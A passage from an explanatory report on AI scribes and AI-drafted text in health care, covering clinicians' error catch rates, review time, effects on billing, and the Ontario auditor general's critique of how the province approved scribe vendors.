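The error rates and catch rates reported so far give a rough idea of what a clinician signs in a day:

flawed notes signed per day = notes × share flawed × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a clinician signs 20 notes a day and catches the error in a third of the flawed ones, as Biro's physicians did with messages. If 31.3% of drafts are flawed, as in the test by Fox and colleagues, the clinician signs about 4.2 flawed notes a day (20 × 0.313 × 2/3). If 5.3% are flawed, as in the UC Davis ratings of serious errors, the clinician signs about 0.7 a day, or three to four in a five-day week.

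| Catch rate | Flawed notes signed per day if 31.3% of drafts are flawed | Flawed notes signed per day if 5.3% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| One half | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Nine tenths | 0.6 | 0.1 |

These inputs come from studies of different tasks, so the results are illustrations, not estimates for any real clinic. The 31.3% comes from staged consultations, and the one-third catch rate comes from replies to patients. At the 24.8% rate, which leaves out invented identities and dates, the clinician would sign 3.3 flawed notes a day instead of 4.2.

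The 5.3% figure is probably too low, because it leaves out serious errors that the physicians overlooked. But the errors they found may be easier than average to catch, in which case a catch rate of one third is too low for them.

The formula also treats a note as either fixed or not, although a note can contain several errors. Fox and colleagues estimated about 265 distinct errors in 177 flawed notes, or about 1.5 per flawed note. A clinician who corrects a wrong dose but misses an invented allergy still signs a flawed note.

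### The time that checking takes

In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, according to O'Kane and colleagues, who draw on two earlier papers. At 20 notes a day, editing would take 90 minutes. By comparison, clinicians in the large study by Rotenstein and colleagues saved 16 minutes of documentation time per eight hours of patient time.

The 16 minutes is what clinicians saved after doing whatever checking they did, so subtracting it from the 90 minutes of editing would wrongly suggest that scribes add 74 minutes to a clinician's day. RheumNow (2026) gives the saving as a 10% decrease, which leaves roughly 145 minutes of documentation per eight patient hours. Ninety minutes of editing would fit within that, but the logs don't record how much of the time clinicians spent checking drafts, adding details the scribe could not know or writing notes without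 the scribe.

Clinicians could spend an extra 48 seconds checking each of 20 notes before they used up the 16 minutes saved. Those who used the scribe in at least half of their visits saved 27.3 minutes, or about 82 seconds per note. If each review took 11.4 minutes, as in Bedi's study, checking 20 notes would take nearly four hours.

Hospitals that expect larger savings will think they have more time for checking. In UChicago Medicine's *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces burnout and fosters patient connection*, Kevin Pearlman, who helped lead one of the studies, reasons that a clinician who sees 20 patients a day and saves two or three minutes on each could recover several hours a week. That would be 40 to 60 minutes a day, enough for a good deal of checking. The study itself found that clinicians using the scribe spent 8.5% less total time in the health record than similar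 clinicians without it, and over 15% less time composing notes. O'Kane and colleagues found that time savings were more consistently favourable in studies with declared financial ties to the product.

Some studies leave out checking when they report time saved. The Toronto simulation's 69.1% reduction in documentation time counts typing, handwriting and pasting but not reading. After the conversation ended, physicians took an average of 209 seconds to finish the note with a scribe and 155 without. The difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.06), and part of it was presumably the wait of about 29 seconds for the draft. Physicians also spent 40 seconds scrolling with a scribe and 10 without. The scribe removed the typing during the visit, which many doctors and patients would welcome, but it may have added work afterwards.

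Clinicians already check selectively. In earlier work that Guo and colleagues summarise, clinicians edited most notes before signing and concentrated on the assessment and plan, the part that records the diagnosis and what happens next. Some used only the sections of the draft that they trusted. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it can miss errors in other sections. The largest group of errors that Fox and colleagues confirmed concerned allergies and medication lists, which often appear outside the assessment and plan.

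### Whether human oversight is a safeguard

Hospitals and regulators usually answer concerns about errors by pointing out that a clinician reviews every draft. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy, has challenged this kind of answer. Green surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argues that people cannot do what the policies expect. Green also argues that the policies create a false sense of security, make faulty tools easier to adopt, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility. According to the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025), Green told the Financial Times that overseers have many cases and a tight schedule.

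The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, raises similar concerns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It warns that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. An overseer needs enough time to react and real authority to override the system. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation using it should treat it as if it were autonomous. A hospital using an AI scribe could apply this advice by asking whether it would accept the drafts if nobody checked them. If not, it needs evidence that its clinicians catch enough of the errors.

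Both arguments are mainly about automated decisions, such as who receives a benefit, whereas a scribe writes a note and leaves the treatment to the clinician. Reviewers of clinical text also catch a fair share of errors, so Green's claim that people can't do the job is too strong here. The claim about false security fits better, because requiring a reviewer for every note doesn't show how many errors reviewers find, and researchers seldom measure that number. *Validating Digital Scribes*, a review of how researchers evaluate these tools, found only three studies that included drafts after a person had edited them.

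Defenders of human review reply that it works when organisations support it properly. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of people working with AI, and 121 reported positive results. The benefits depended on training, on how well the tool fitted the work and on whether users trusted it to the right degree. This is a serious objection to the claim that oversight always fails. But only 11 of the studies concerned documentation or administration. Nine of those were positive, mostly on measures such as whether staff found the tool useful and acceptable, and only four assessed the quality of the output. A tool can do well on such measures even if staff catch few of its errors.

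*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* cautions against applying evidence from older speech-recognition systems directly to scribes, which limits how much defenders can rely on the success of human review with those systems' notes.

Targeted review is more promising, since nobody has time to check everything. O'Kane and colleagues suggest a checklist that includes diagnosis, medication, units, left and right, and the advice given to the patient about when to seek help. A clinician can ask "what did we agree about medication?" before reading that part of the draft, which at least prompts a search for missing facts. The suggestion is reasonable, but they do not report testing whether it helps clinicians catch more errors.

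There is less evidence for training than its popularity suggests. Wrong advice misled the 44 physicians even though they had all taken the 20-hour course. The trial had no untrained group, though, so they might have done worse without it. Dratsch told RSNA, the radiology society whose journal published the mammography experiment, that people show less automation bias when they feel accountable for their own decisions. By that reasoning, having to sign the note should make clinicians more careful, but it can't help them recall a detail they have forgotten or give them time to look for it.

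## Back-office work: messages, billing codes and insurance paperwork

Much of the text that AI drafts in health care goes to workers who were not at the consultation. A nurse answering patients' messages, a coder, or a clerk preparing an insurance request can compare a draft only with the record, and an AI scribe may have written the record too. These workers can catch a draft that contradicts the record, but they will usually miss an error already in the record. In most deployments, staff do not use most AI-drafted replies to patients, and the drafts save little or no time. AI scribes and coding tools seem to increase what hospitals bill, though it is unclear how much of the increase is unjustified.

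### How a false diagnosis spreads

In the UC Davis pilot, one draft falsely stated that the patient had diabetes. The physician noticed, but a colleague with less time might have signed a similar note.

The coder working from that note adds the code for diabetes. If an AI tool suggested the code, the coder checks it against the note and finds that they match. The hospital then sends the claim to the insurer, so two organisations now have the false diagnosis on file.

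Months later, another doctor sees diabetes in the record and hesitates to prescribe steroid tablets, which raise blood sugar, to a patient who could safely take them. An AI scribe that draws on the existing record may copy diabetes into the next note, and an AI handoff summary may repeat it to the ward nurses. A reader could then easily think that several documents confirm the diabetes, although they all come from one sentence.

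This case is invented, but every step in it is routine. An audit may not catch the error, because auditors commonly check whether the note supports the code, and here it does. To find it, someone would have to look at evidence that the scribe didn't write, such as a normal blood sugar result or a medication list with no diabetes drug on it. The recording would confirm the error, but some tools may not store recordings or transcripts, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office.

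One of the scribes that Fox and colleagues tested left out diagnoses that the clinician had said aloud. The hospital may then be paid too little, because a coder can't bill for a diagnosis that isn't in the note, and the insurer may refuse to cover a treatment that the record doesn't justify. A refusal is a nuisance for the patient, but it at least prompts someone to check the note again, whereas nobody has a reason to check when an insurer pays a claim with a false diagnosis.

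### Replies to patients

People who check draft replies are better placed than coders to catch errors, because they can read the patient's own words. Even so, the physicians in Biro's experiment missed the errors in two-thirds of the flawed drafts. Studies of drafts in daily use have mostly measured how often staff use them and how long replies take.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties at a Dutch university hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. Epic's software sent each patient's message and parts of the chart to GPT-4, which drafted a reply. The clinician could start from the draft or from a blank page, but could not send the draft without opening it.

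Clinicians started from the draft in 529 of 919 replies, or 58%. But in 302 of those, less than a tenth of the wording they sent matched the draft, so they made real use of it in only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total. Use varied widely by specialty, with neurologists starting from the draft 95% of the time and gastroenterologists 30%.

The drafts did not save time overall. Clinicians who kept more than a tenth of the draft took a median of 153 seconds per reply, compared with 157 for those who started from a blank page, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who used the draft spent 14 seconds less writing but 19 seconds more between last opening the message and starting the reply, presumably reading the draft. Their replies were also longer, at 54 words compared with 34.

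In one exchange from the study, a patient asked about sending a stool sample after a norovirus infection, and the draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The physician knew which test the sample was for and changed the advice to four weeks. Someone who had not looked up the test could reasonably have sent the draft unchanged.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) did find that AI drafts saved time. The study analysed computer logs for 75 staff at New York University's health system between October 2023 and August 2024. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts, and using one cut the time to answer a message by 6.76%, or about 20 seconds according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*.

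The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered. The researchers estimated that reading a draft adds 135% to the time spent reading the patient's message. If a message takes 15 seconds to read, the draft takes another 20, so reading one unused draft cancels the time saved by using another. The researchers could not tell from the logs how often staff read the drafts they didn't use.

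| Source | Staff | How often they used drafts | Effect on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | 100 clinicians, Netherlands | 58% of replies, about 25% with more than a tenth of the draft kept | no significant difference |
| *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* | 75 staff, New York | 19.4% | 6.76% faster |
| Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, on a study by Garcia | 162 staff, primary care and gastroenterology | 20% | no change |
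| Hu and colleagues, on a study by Tai-Seale | 52 physicians with access to drafts | not reported | longer reading, no change in replying |

Staff may still find the drafts useful. In Garcia's study, they reported a lower workload and less exhaustion, even though the logs showed no time saved. Some scribe users similarly felt less tired without finishing sooner. These deployments used models from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may write better drafts.

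### The Dartmouth analysis

In July 2026, Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* reported on a Dartmouth analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the report, used about 144,000 of those conversations to train models and 700 messages for its tests. The commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were tested on only 100 of the 700, which were partly synthetic to protect patients' privacy.

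Seegmiller and colleagues compared each AI draft with a reply that a clinician had written to the same message. Precision is the share of the draft that matches the clinician's reply, and recall is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. They combined the two into one score:

edit-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain, scored 0.26. Its drafts contained 43% of what the clinicians wrote, but only 20% of each draft matched, so a clinician who wanted to send their own version would delete most of it. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the score as about 26% less editing. They didn't time anyone or test the drafts with working clinicians, so the study can't confirm the headline's suggestion that drafts may add to clinicians' work.

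Clinicians answer the same message differently, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a draft is wrong. When Seegmiller and colleagues used one clinician's reply as the draft for another clinician, it scored 0.24, slightly below Gemini.

A more worrying result is that the smaller models in the study, without special instructions or training, asked about symptoms in only 2% of their drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 34% of replies. Patient Care Online describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote about persistent nausea. The AI suggested changes to her diet, whereas the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer could easily approve the dietary advice because it contains no false statement. Vendors may be able to fix much of this problem, since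 additional training on clinicians' preferences raised the share of drafts that asked about symptoms to 29%.

### Who reviews the replies

Nurses, medical assistants and pharmacists, like doctors, review AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports on staff at the University of Colorado's health system who tried a drafting tool. According to Hu and colleagues, the participants were 12 nurses, 14 medical assistants and 93 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They used 12% of the drafts. Nurses were the most likely to recommend the tool, and more than 90% of them thought it improved efficiency, empathy and tone. The sample of nurses is small, but it suggests that staff who didn't choose a tool may still like it.

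The New York researchers observed that drafts allowed more messages to go to support staff instead of clinicians. That could relieve doctors and get patients quicker answers, but the person checking a draft may be less able to recognise bad medical advice. A medical assistant may not notice, for example, that a reply about nausea fails to ask about pregnancy.

A California bill sponsored by the state's nurses' association would address part of this problem. As amended in July 2026, AB 1979 would stop clinics and hospitals from using AI to direct unlicensed staff in tasks that legally require a licence, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026). It would still allow AI to write messages that involve no professional judgment, such as reminders. Epic opposed the bill, and Kaiser Permanente opposed it unless legislators amended it.

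Under another California law, AB 3030, health facilities and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must say so and explain how to reach a person. Messages about appointments or bills are exempt, according to a law firm's summary, ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*. The California Legislature's *California AB 3030 Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services* (2024) also exempts any message that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed".

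The exemption is understandable, since a doctor who rewrites a draft has more or less written the message. But it sets no minimum for how thorough the review must be. A physician who reads the draft about the child with ketoacidosis, misses the danger and sends it unchanged has still read and reviewed it, so the clinic need not tell the family that AI wrote the advice. If the only reviewer is an assistant with no licence or certificate, the clinic must include the disclaimer.

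Some health systems disclose more than this law requires. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reproduces a draft with a closing line stating that software generated part of the message and that a named person reviewed and edited it. A patient who reads this has a reason to question advice that seems odd. However, the line appears in the draft before anyone has reviewed or edited it.

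### How scribes affect billing

American insurers pay more for a visit that a clinician bills at a higher level of complexity. For hospital stays, extra diagnoses can move a patient into a better-paid category. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) explains that human coders used to search charts, test results and notes for these diagnoses. Billing was already rising under that system. The paper cites a study in which better-paid categories became more common between 2012 and 2016, although patients had not become sicker.

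AI can raise billing in several ways. A scribe may record problems that a hurried doctor would have left out of the note. It may also suggest codes the doctor would not have added, and doctors who spend less time on notes may see more patients, as Advisory Board (2026) explains.

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) study offers a rough way to separate these effects. Physicians who adopted scribes generated 5.8% more billing units a week, but UCSF reports that they also had 2.8% more patient encounters. Dividing 1.058 by 1.028 gives about 2.9% more billing per encounter, so about half of the increase came from extra visits and the rest from billing more for each one.

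Health systems and vendors report larger gains than the researchers do:

| Source | Reported gain | Per clinician per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rotenstein and colleagues | $167 a month from extra visits | about $2,000 |
| UCSF | 5.8% more billing units, at Medicare rates | about $3,000 |
| Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, on one health system | $1,004 a month | about $12,000 |
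| HLTH (2026), on one vendor's marketing | "recovered revenue" | about $13,000 |

The two lower figures come from comparisons with clinicians who did not use scribes, so those figures are a better guide to the average user's results. The higher figures may be accurate for the places they describe, but health systems with disappointing results have less reason to publicise them.

Other reports have similar findings. At Riverside Health in Virginia, clinicians with a scribe recorded 11% more billing units and 14% more of the diagnoses that insurers use to judge how ill a patient is, according to Digital Health Insights. At Texas Oncology, documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit.

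Trilliant Health, a data company, did a broader analysis of insurance claims from 2018 to 2024 at six large health systems that had announced they were using scribes. HLTH reports that the share of new-patient visits billed at the two highest levels rose at all six, by 12 to 20 percentage points. This is weaker evidence about scribes than it seems, because the period began years before most clinicians had one, and the American rules for choosing a visit's level changed in 2021. Allison Oakes, Trilliant's research chief, told Healthcare Innovation in *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?* that the increase may reflect better documentation.

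### Insurers' objections and hospitals' reply

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA), which represents a large group of US insurers, estimates that more aggressive, AI-enabled coding may account for about $2.3 billion in spending. Its main example is anaemia after childbirth. At the hospitals where coding grew fastest, the share of maternity patients with this diagnosis rose from 4.0% in spring 2022 to 12.3% in early 2025, according to HealthLeaders. BCBSA says many of these patients never received treatments it would have expected, such as blood transfusions. In September 2026 it published another estimate, of $942 million over two years (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The two estimates may cover some of the same claims, so they shouldn't be added together.

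Comparing codes with treatment is a sensible method because it does not rely on a note that AI may have written. But doctors usually treat mild anaemia with iron tablets, not a transfusion, so many of the extra diagnoses could be real. BCBSA also inferred AI's role from the pattern of claims, which hospitals could have produced by telling human coders to look for anaemia.

The American Hospital Association calls the accusations "unsubstantiated". AHA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes more intensive coding partly to an older and sicker population, and 19% of the growth in hospital expenses between 2019 and 2024 to the care of more complex patients. This is a fair explanation for some of the national trend, but it doesn't explain well why one diagnosis tripled in three years at a minority of hospitals. Vendors explain that better by saying that doctors and coders had failed to record these conditions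 for years and the software now finds them.

The two sides seem to agree on more in private. *Administrative AI* (2026) describes a workshop that the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates health technology, held in January 2026 with leaders from hospitals, insurers, vendors and government. According to Advisory Board, the institute's director, Caroline Pearson, recalled participants saying "it's quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity". They could all accept that and still disagree about whether the old bills were too low or the new ones are too high.

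Settling that question would require reviewing individual charts, ideally with recordings of the visits, because a note and its code can agree while both overstate what happened. In the test by Fox and colleagues, scribes recorded examinations that never took place, but the researchers did not check whether such sentences would raise a bill.

Some insurers are already cutting payments. Digital Health Insights reports that in October 2025 Cigna began automatically paying many mid- and high-level visits at one level lower unless the documentation clearly supports the higher code. PHTI says the effect of such cuts is not yet known. They will reduce some inflated bills, but a doctor who billed correctly and wrote a short note may also lose money. Because the policy rewards long notes, it gives clinics another reason to buy an AI scribe.

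### Coders and audits

Coders must decide whether to accept codes that AI tools suggest and insurers may challenge. The hospital may earn less if a coder rejects a suggested code, but someone may have to defend a weak one in an audit if the coder accepts it. Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, warns doctors that auditors and lawyers are starting to read AI-written notes closely, and coders work from the same notes.

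According to GAO, tools that suggest billing codes for coders to review are already widely used, and newer ones may assign codes by themselves. These tools could make coders faster or replace them. One developer told GAO that its software was more than 95% accurate at a five-hospital system and cut the emergency departments' coding costs by over $1 million a year.

If 95% accuracy means that 95% of individual codes are right, and errors are independent, a claim with four codes has about a 19% chance of containing at least one wrong code (1 − 0.95^4). Accuracy is also normally judged by whether the code matches the note, so software that correctly codes a false diagnosis would be scored as accurate.

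GAO found few independent studies of these tools' accuracy. There is even less evidence about the people who check the tools' output. None of the billing figures above shows how many wrong suggestions coders catch, how long they have for each chart or whether anyone consulted them before buying the software. A University of Minnesota School of Public Health study of scribes will examine clinicians' productivity, coding intensity and health spending. It should help settle the dispute about bills, but coders' work isn't one of its main subjects.

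### Requests for an insurer's approval

Many American insurers require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a drug or procedure before they will pay for it. *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* (Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that requests take up 12 to 13 hours of a physician's week. A tool that drafts these requests well could spare staff a tedious job and get patients treated sooner.

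Aiumtrakul and colleagues had ChatGPT-5 write 29 letters requesting kidney drugs for fictitious patients. Two reviewers checked each letter, and a third resolved disagreements. The reasoning was strong in 26 letters and adequate in the other three. Only one letter contained a false statement, in which it cited a trial of an anaemia drug to support the use of a drug that lowers phosphate.

The diagnosis codes were less reliable. They were entirely correct in 23 of the 29 letters (79.3%), though with so few letters the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 90%. The most common mistake was coding stage 3b kidney disease for patients whose kidney function, around 46 to 50 on the usual scale, put them in the milder stage 3a. Another letter gave two codes for the same disease, one with kidney involvement and one without.

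A clerk who never met the patient could catch both of these errors, and so could simple software, because the kidney function result is in the record and the two codes contradict each other. It would take more expertise to notice that the letter for eculizumab, a drug that makes meningitis more likely, left out the vaccination that patients need.

The test was easier than real work in one important way, because the researchers supplied the correct facts about each patient. In a clinic, the software may take those facts from a note that contains an error. If the note leaves out a drug the patient has already tried, a well-written letter will also omit it, and the insurer may refuse the request, saying the patient should try that drug first. Aiumtrakul and colleagues did not test how insurers would respond.

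Faster requests do not necessarily reduce total work. According to Fierce Healthcare's *AI speeds up prior auth, coding while driving higher costs*, organisations at the Peterson workshop reported less administrative burden but more transactions and higher costs. If clinics and insurers can both produce paperwork easily, they may send each other more of it.

### Insurers' staff and software

Insurers used software to speed up refusals before language models were common. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged tests and procedures that did not match the diagnoses on Cigna's list, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting technology and not AI, that it sped up payment for routine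 services, and that it didn't deny anyone care because the reviews came after treatment.

The same year, the health news site STAT reported on naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that managed patients' care after hospital stays. Its software predicted how long a patient would need in a nursing home, and managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction. UnitedHealth said the tool was a guide for planning care and did not decide coverage.

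Patients or their families sued both companies, and in early 2025 federal judges allowed parts of each case to proceed. If the reports are right, both companies kept people in the process but gave them little room to disagree with the software. Cigna's doctors had no time to open a patient's file, and naviHealth's staff had to justify any departure from the predicted date, even when they knew a good deal about the patient.

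## How Ontario approved scribes that made errors in its own test

Doctors in Ontario can pick an AI scribe from a list of products the province has approved, which should help them because few clinics could test a scribe themselves. But all 20 of the scribes first approved had made errors in the province's own test, and the accuracy of their notes counted for less than 4% of the score used to approve them.

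The details come from *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published by the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario on 12 May 2026. The auditor general, Shelley Spence, examined how Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, chose the vendors. Supply Ontario consulted the Ministry of Health, the provincial agency Ontario Health, and OntarioMD, which helps doctors adopt digital tools, when designing the process.

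### How vendors got onto the list

In the first stage, vendors attested that their products met certain requirements, such as having security controls and producing comprehensive notes. Vendors that did so moved on to a second stage, where they needed at least 371 of 530 points (70%) for approval. Health care providers have been able to buy from the list of approved scribes since April 2025, but they can also buy scribes that aren't on it.

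| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal compliance | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| Safeguards against bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| Security of the system | 63 | 11% | 45 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 2% | 3 |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report (an outside audit of security controls) | 20 | 4% | 7 |
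| Accepting the standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as templates and handling several speakers | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Business, such as interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of medical notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

Supply Ontario set no minimum for any single criterion. A bidder could therefore score zero for accuracy, bias and all three security lines and still have far more points than it needed:

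530 − 20 − 10 − 63 − 10 − 20 = 407

This is an extreme case, because the bidder would need nearly full marks for everything else. But even the average approved vendor scored more than it needed to pass. Without its 12 points for accuracy, it would still have passed with 393. It could also have lost all its points for bias, the threat and privacy assessments and the SOC 2 report, and still passed with 377.

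By contrast, a bidder with no points for its presence in Ontario needed a perfect score on everything else to reach the pass mark of 371. The province may have good economic reasons to favour local companies, but its scoring made it almost impossible for a vendor without local ties to get onto the list, while still allowing vendors whose scribes produced inaccurate notes.

### The accuracy test

Supply Ontario gave every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran the recordings through their own software and sent back the notes, with a signed statement that the notes were unedited. Medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health then judged whether each note was accurate and complete.

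Supply Ontario did not require a live demonstration, so no evaluator watched the scribes at work. The auditor points out that a vendor could have processed the recordings several times or altered the notes. If a vendor submitted only its best attempt, its scribe's usual notes were worse than the ones the evaluators read.

| Problem in the notes | Approved vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Hallucinated information or treatment suggestions | 9 |
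| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Missed key mental health details in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed mental health details, fully or partly, in both tests | 6 |

Some scribes added a referral for therapy or an order for blood tests that were not in the recordings. Evaluators also found the statement "no masses found" when nobody had discussed masses. A doctor who read that later could assume a colleague had checked for a lump.

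Two recordings are too few to estimate any scribe's error rate. Every vendor worked from the same two, so one unclear drug name could account for many of the 12 wrong drugs. Even so, a scribe that gets the drug wrong in one of two staged consultations needs more testing before doctors rely on it.

The test was part of the vendor evaluation, so the evaluators had recorded these errors before Supply Ontario approved the vendors. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026), a summary of a June meeting at which Spence presented the audit, wrongly describes the testing as "subsequent" to the evaluation.

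### Missing security reports

Eleven of the 20 approved vendors supplied no outside security audit or certification, and five supplied no threat or privacy assessments. Bidders could offer a timeline for providing security documents instead of the documents themselves, so a missing document did not necessarily disqualify them. All 20 vendors declared that they maintained the necessary paperwork.

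When vendors did supply a SOC 2 report, evaluators checked whether it had arrived on time and noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered the risks of AI. They also took vendors at their word about storing and processing data in Canada. Vendors had to describe their controls against bias but did not have to supply test results, even though a scribe that struggles with a patient's accent could get important details wrong.

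Doctors got a more reassuring account. Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*, the web page for the list, tells buyers that vendors "were required to provide at least one industry-recognized certification". A doctor would naturally take this to mean every vendor had provided one. In February 2026, Supply Ontario's *Ontario AI Scribe Program* (2026) promised clinicians a "safe, secure, and vetted tool". OntarioMD tells doctors the list "removes the guesswork" from choosing a scribe.

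Supply Ontario's page of vendor profiles gives doctors little help in judging accuracy. It is largely marketing, and one profile describes its product as "one of the most accurate AI scribes available". The audit does not identify which scribes made which errors, so a doctor reading it can't tell whether the scribe in their own clinic recorded the wrong drug in the test.

Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, family doctors who use AI scribes and study health technology, say the most significant finding is the reliance on vendors' own claims. In their Healthy Debate article, *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, they acknowledge that doctors can do their own checks, choose another product or use no scribe. But they note that doctors had been assured that the approved scribes met provincial requirements, and they call for independent verification.

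Independent verification would address the security gaps, where Supply Ontario often had only a vendor's declaration. It would do less for accuracy, because medical professionals had already read the notes and recorded the errors, but Supply Ontario gave their findings too few points to affect most approvals.

### The minister's reply

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, replied that the errors occurred only in testing. "That's not actually in operational use with doctors," Crawford said, according to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*. Crawford also said that practitioners always review the notes before making a decision.

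The province approved all 20 of these scribes after they made errors in its test, and a test protects patients only if the buyer acts on the results. Nobody has shown that the errors harmed a patient, but doctors now use AI scribes in real appointments. Spence told reporters that her doctor had used one at a recent visit, and that she had asked the doctor to check the transcript afterwards.

The argument that doctors review the notes is weaker than it sounds, because clinicians missed many errors in the experiments on checking AI drafts. A doctor who has just prescribed a drug may well notice if the note names the wrong one, but is more likely to overlook a missing detail about the patient's mental health. Of the 20 scribes, 17 left out such details.

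Crawford added that doctors who use scribes save five to seven hours a week on average. The saving in the large American study would come to 80 minutes over five days with eight patient hours each, so Crawford's figure is about four to five times as large. Even if it is right for Ontario, patients can't use it to judge whether their notes are accurate.

*Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care* (Pettigrew and Longhurst, 2026) argues that clinical review does not guarantee accuracy. The evidence supports this, but that doesn't mean every patient should refuse a scribe, because notes that doctors write themselves contain errors too.

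### Whether the test is out of date

Other defenders of the programme object that the test is old. Will Falk, a consultant who has written a report on AI in Canadian health care, told Canadian Healthcare Technology that hallucinations in "2024-era scribes" were already known and that every serious deployment assumes clinicians will review the notes (*Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, 2026). Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton who helped develop a scribe, makes a similar point in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026).

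They are right that the results are a poor guide to how often today's versions make mistakes, but the test of three commercial scribes published in August 2026 shows that scribes still make them. The objection also undermines the list of approved scribes, which runs until April 2028, because the approvals are based on the same 2024 test.

Falk argues more convincingly that without a list, clinicians may turn to consumer tools that nobody oversees. An incident in the audit supports this concern. In September 2024, before the list existed, a former hospital employee's unapproved transcription tool recorded patients' information at a meeting and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Even an imperfect list could protect patients if it keeps doctors away from such tools.

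Doctors who use scribes also describe benefits. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, told Glauser that a scribe makes it possible to look at patients and get home 30 minutes earlier. Haque always reviews the notes, and corrected one that said a patient abstained from alcohol when the patient had two drinks a week.

### Supply Ontario's disagreement over the scoring

Spence made five recommendations to Supply Ontario. It agreed with four and partly agreed with the fifth, rejecting the advice to give more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy. Some of its other replies promise less than the word "agrees" suggests:

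| Recommendation | Supply Ontario's reply |
|---|---|
| Give security, privacy, bias and accuracy more weight | Disagrees |
| Set minimum scores for them | Agrees, to emphasise security and privacy |
| Follow best practice elsewhere and make users confirm that they reviewed each note | Agrees, and will study whether confirmation is feasible |
| Obtain and assess outside security reports | Agrees; current contracts require a SOC 2 report every year, and future bids may "where feasible" |
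| Obtain bias test results or run its own tests | Agrees, and will require results from vendors |
| Require live demonstrations | Agrees, and will "consider" them |

Supply Ontario argues that the mandatory requirements and the scored criteria together give these subjects enough weight. This is a reasonable defence for security and privacy. The auditor highlights a few criteria worth 2% or 4%, but all the criteria for privacy, legal and security controls, including bias, make up 223 points, or 42% of the total.

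The defence is much weaker for accuracy. Some of the 47 points for clinical format also concern accuracy, because vendors had to say whether they monitor and improve it. But even if all 47 counted, accuracy would have only 67 points, compared with 159 for domestic presence. The mandatory stage adds little, since vendors only attested that their scribes produced comprehensive notes.

A minimum score would matter more than a higher weight. If a bidder had to earn, say, 15 of the 20 points for accuracy, it could not make up for inaccurate notes with points for an office in Toronto. Supply Ontario has promised minimum scores for future AI purchases, but its reply mentions only security and privacy as the reasons for them. Unless Supply Ontario also sets a minimum for accuracy, it could again approve a vendor that scored zero on it.

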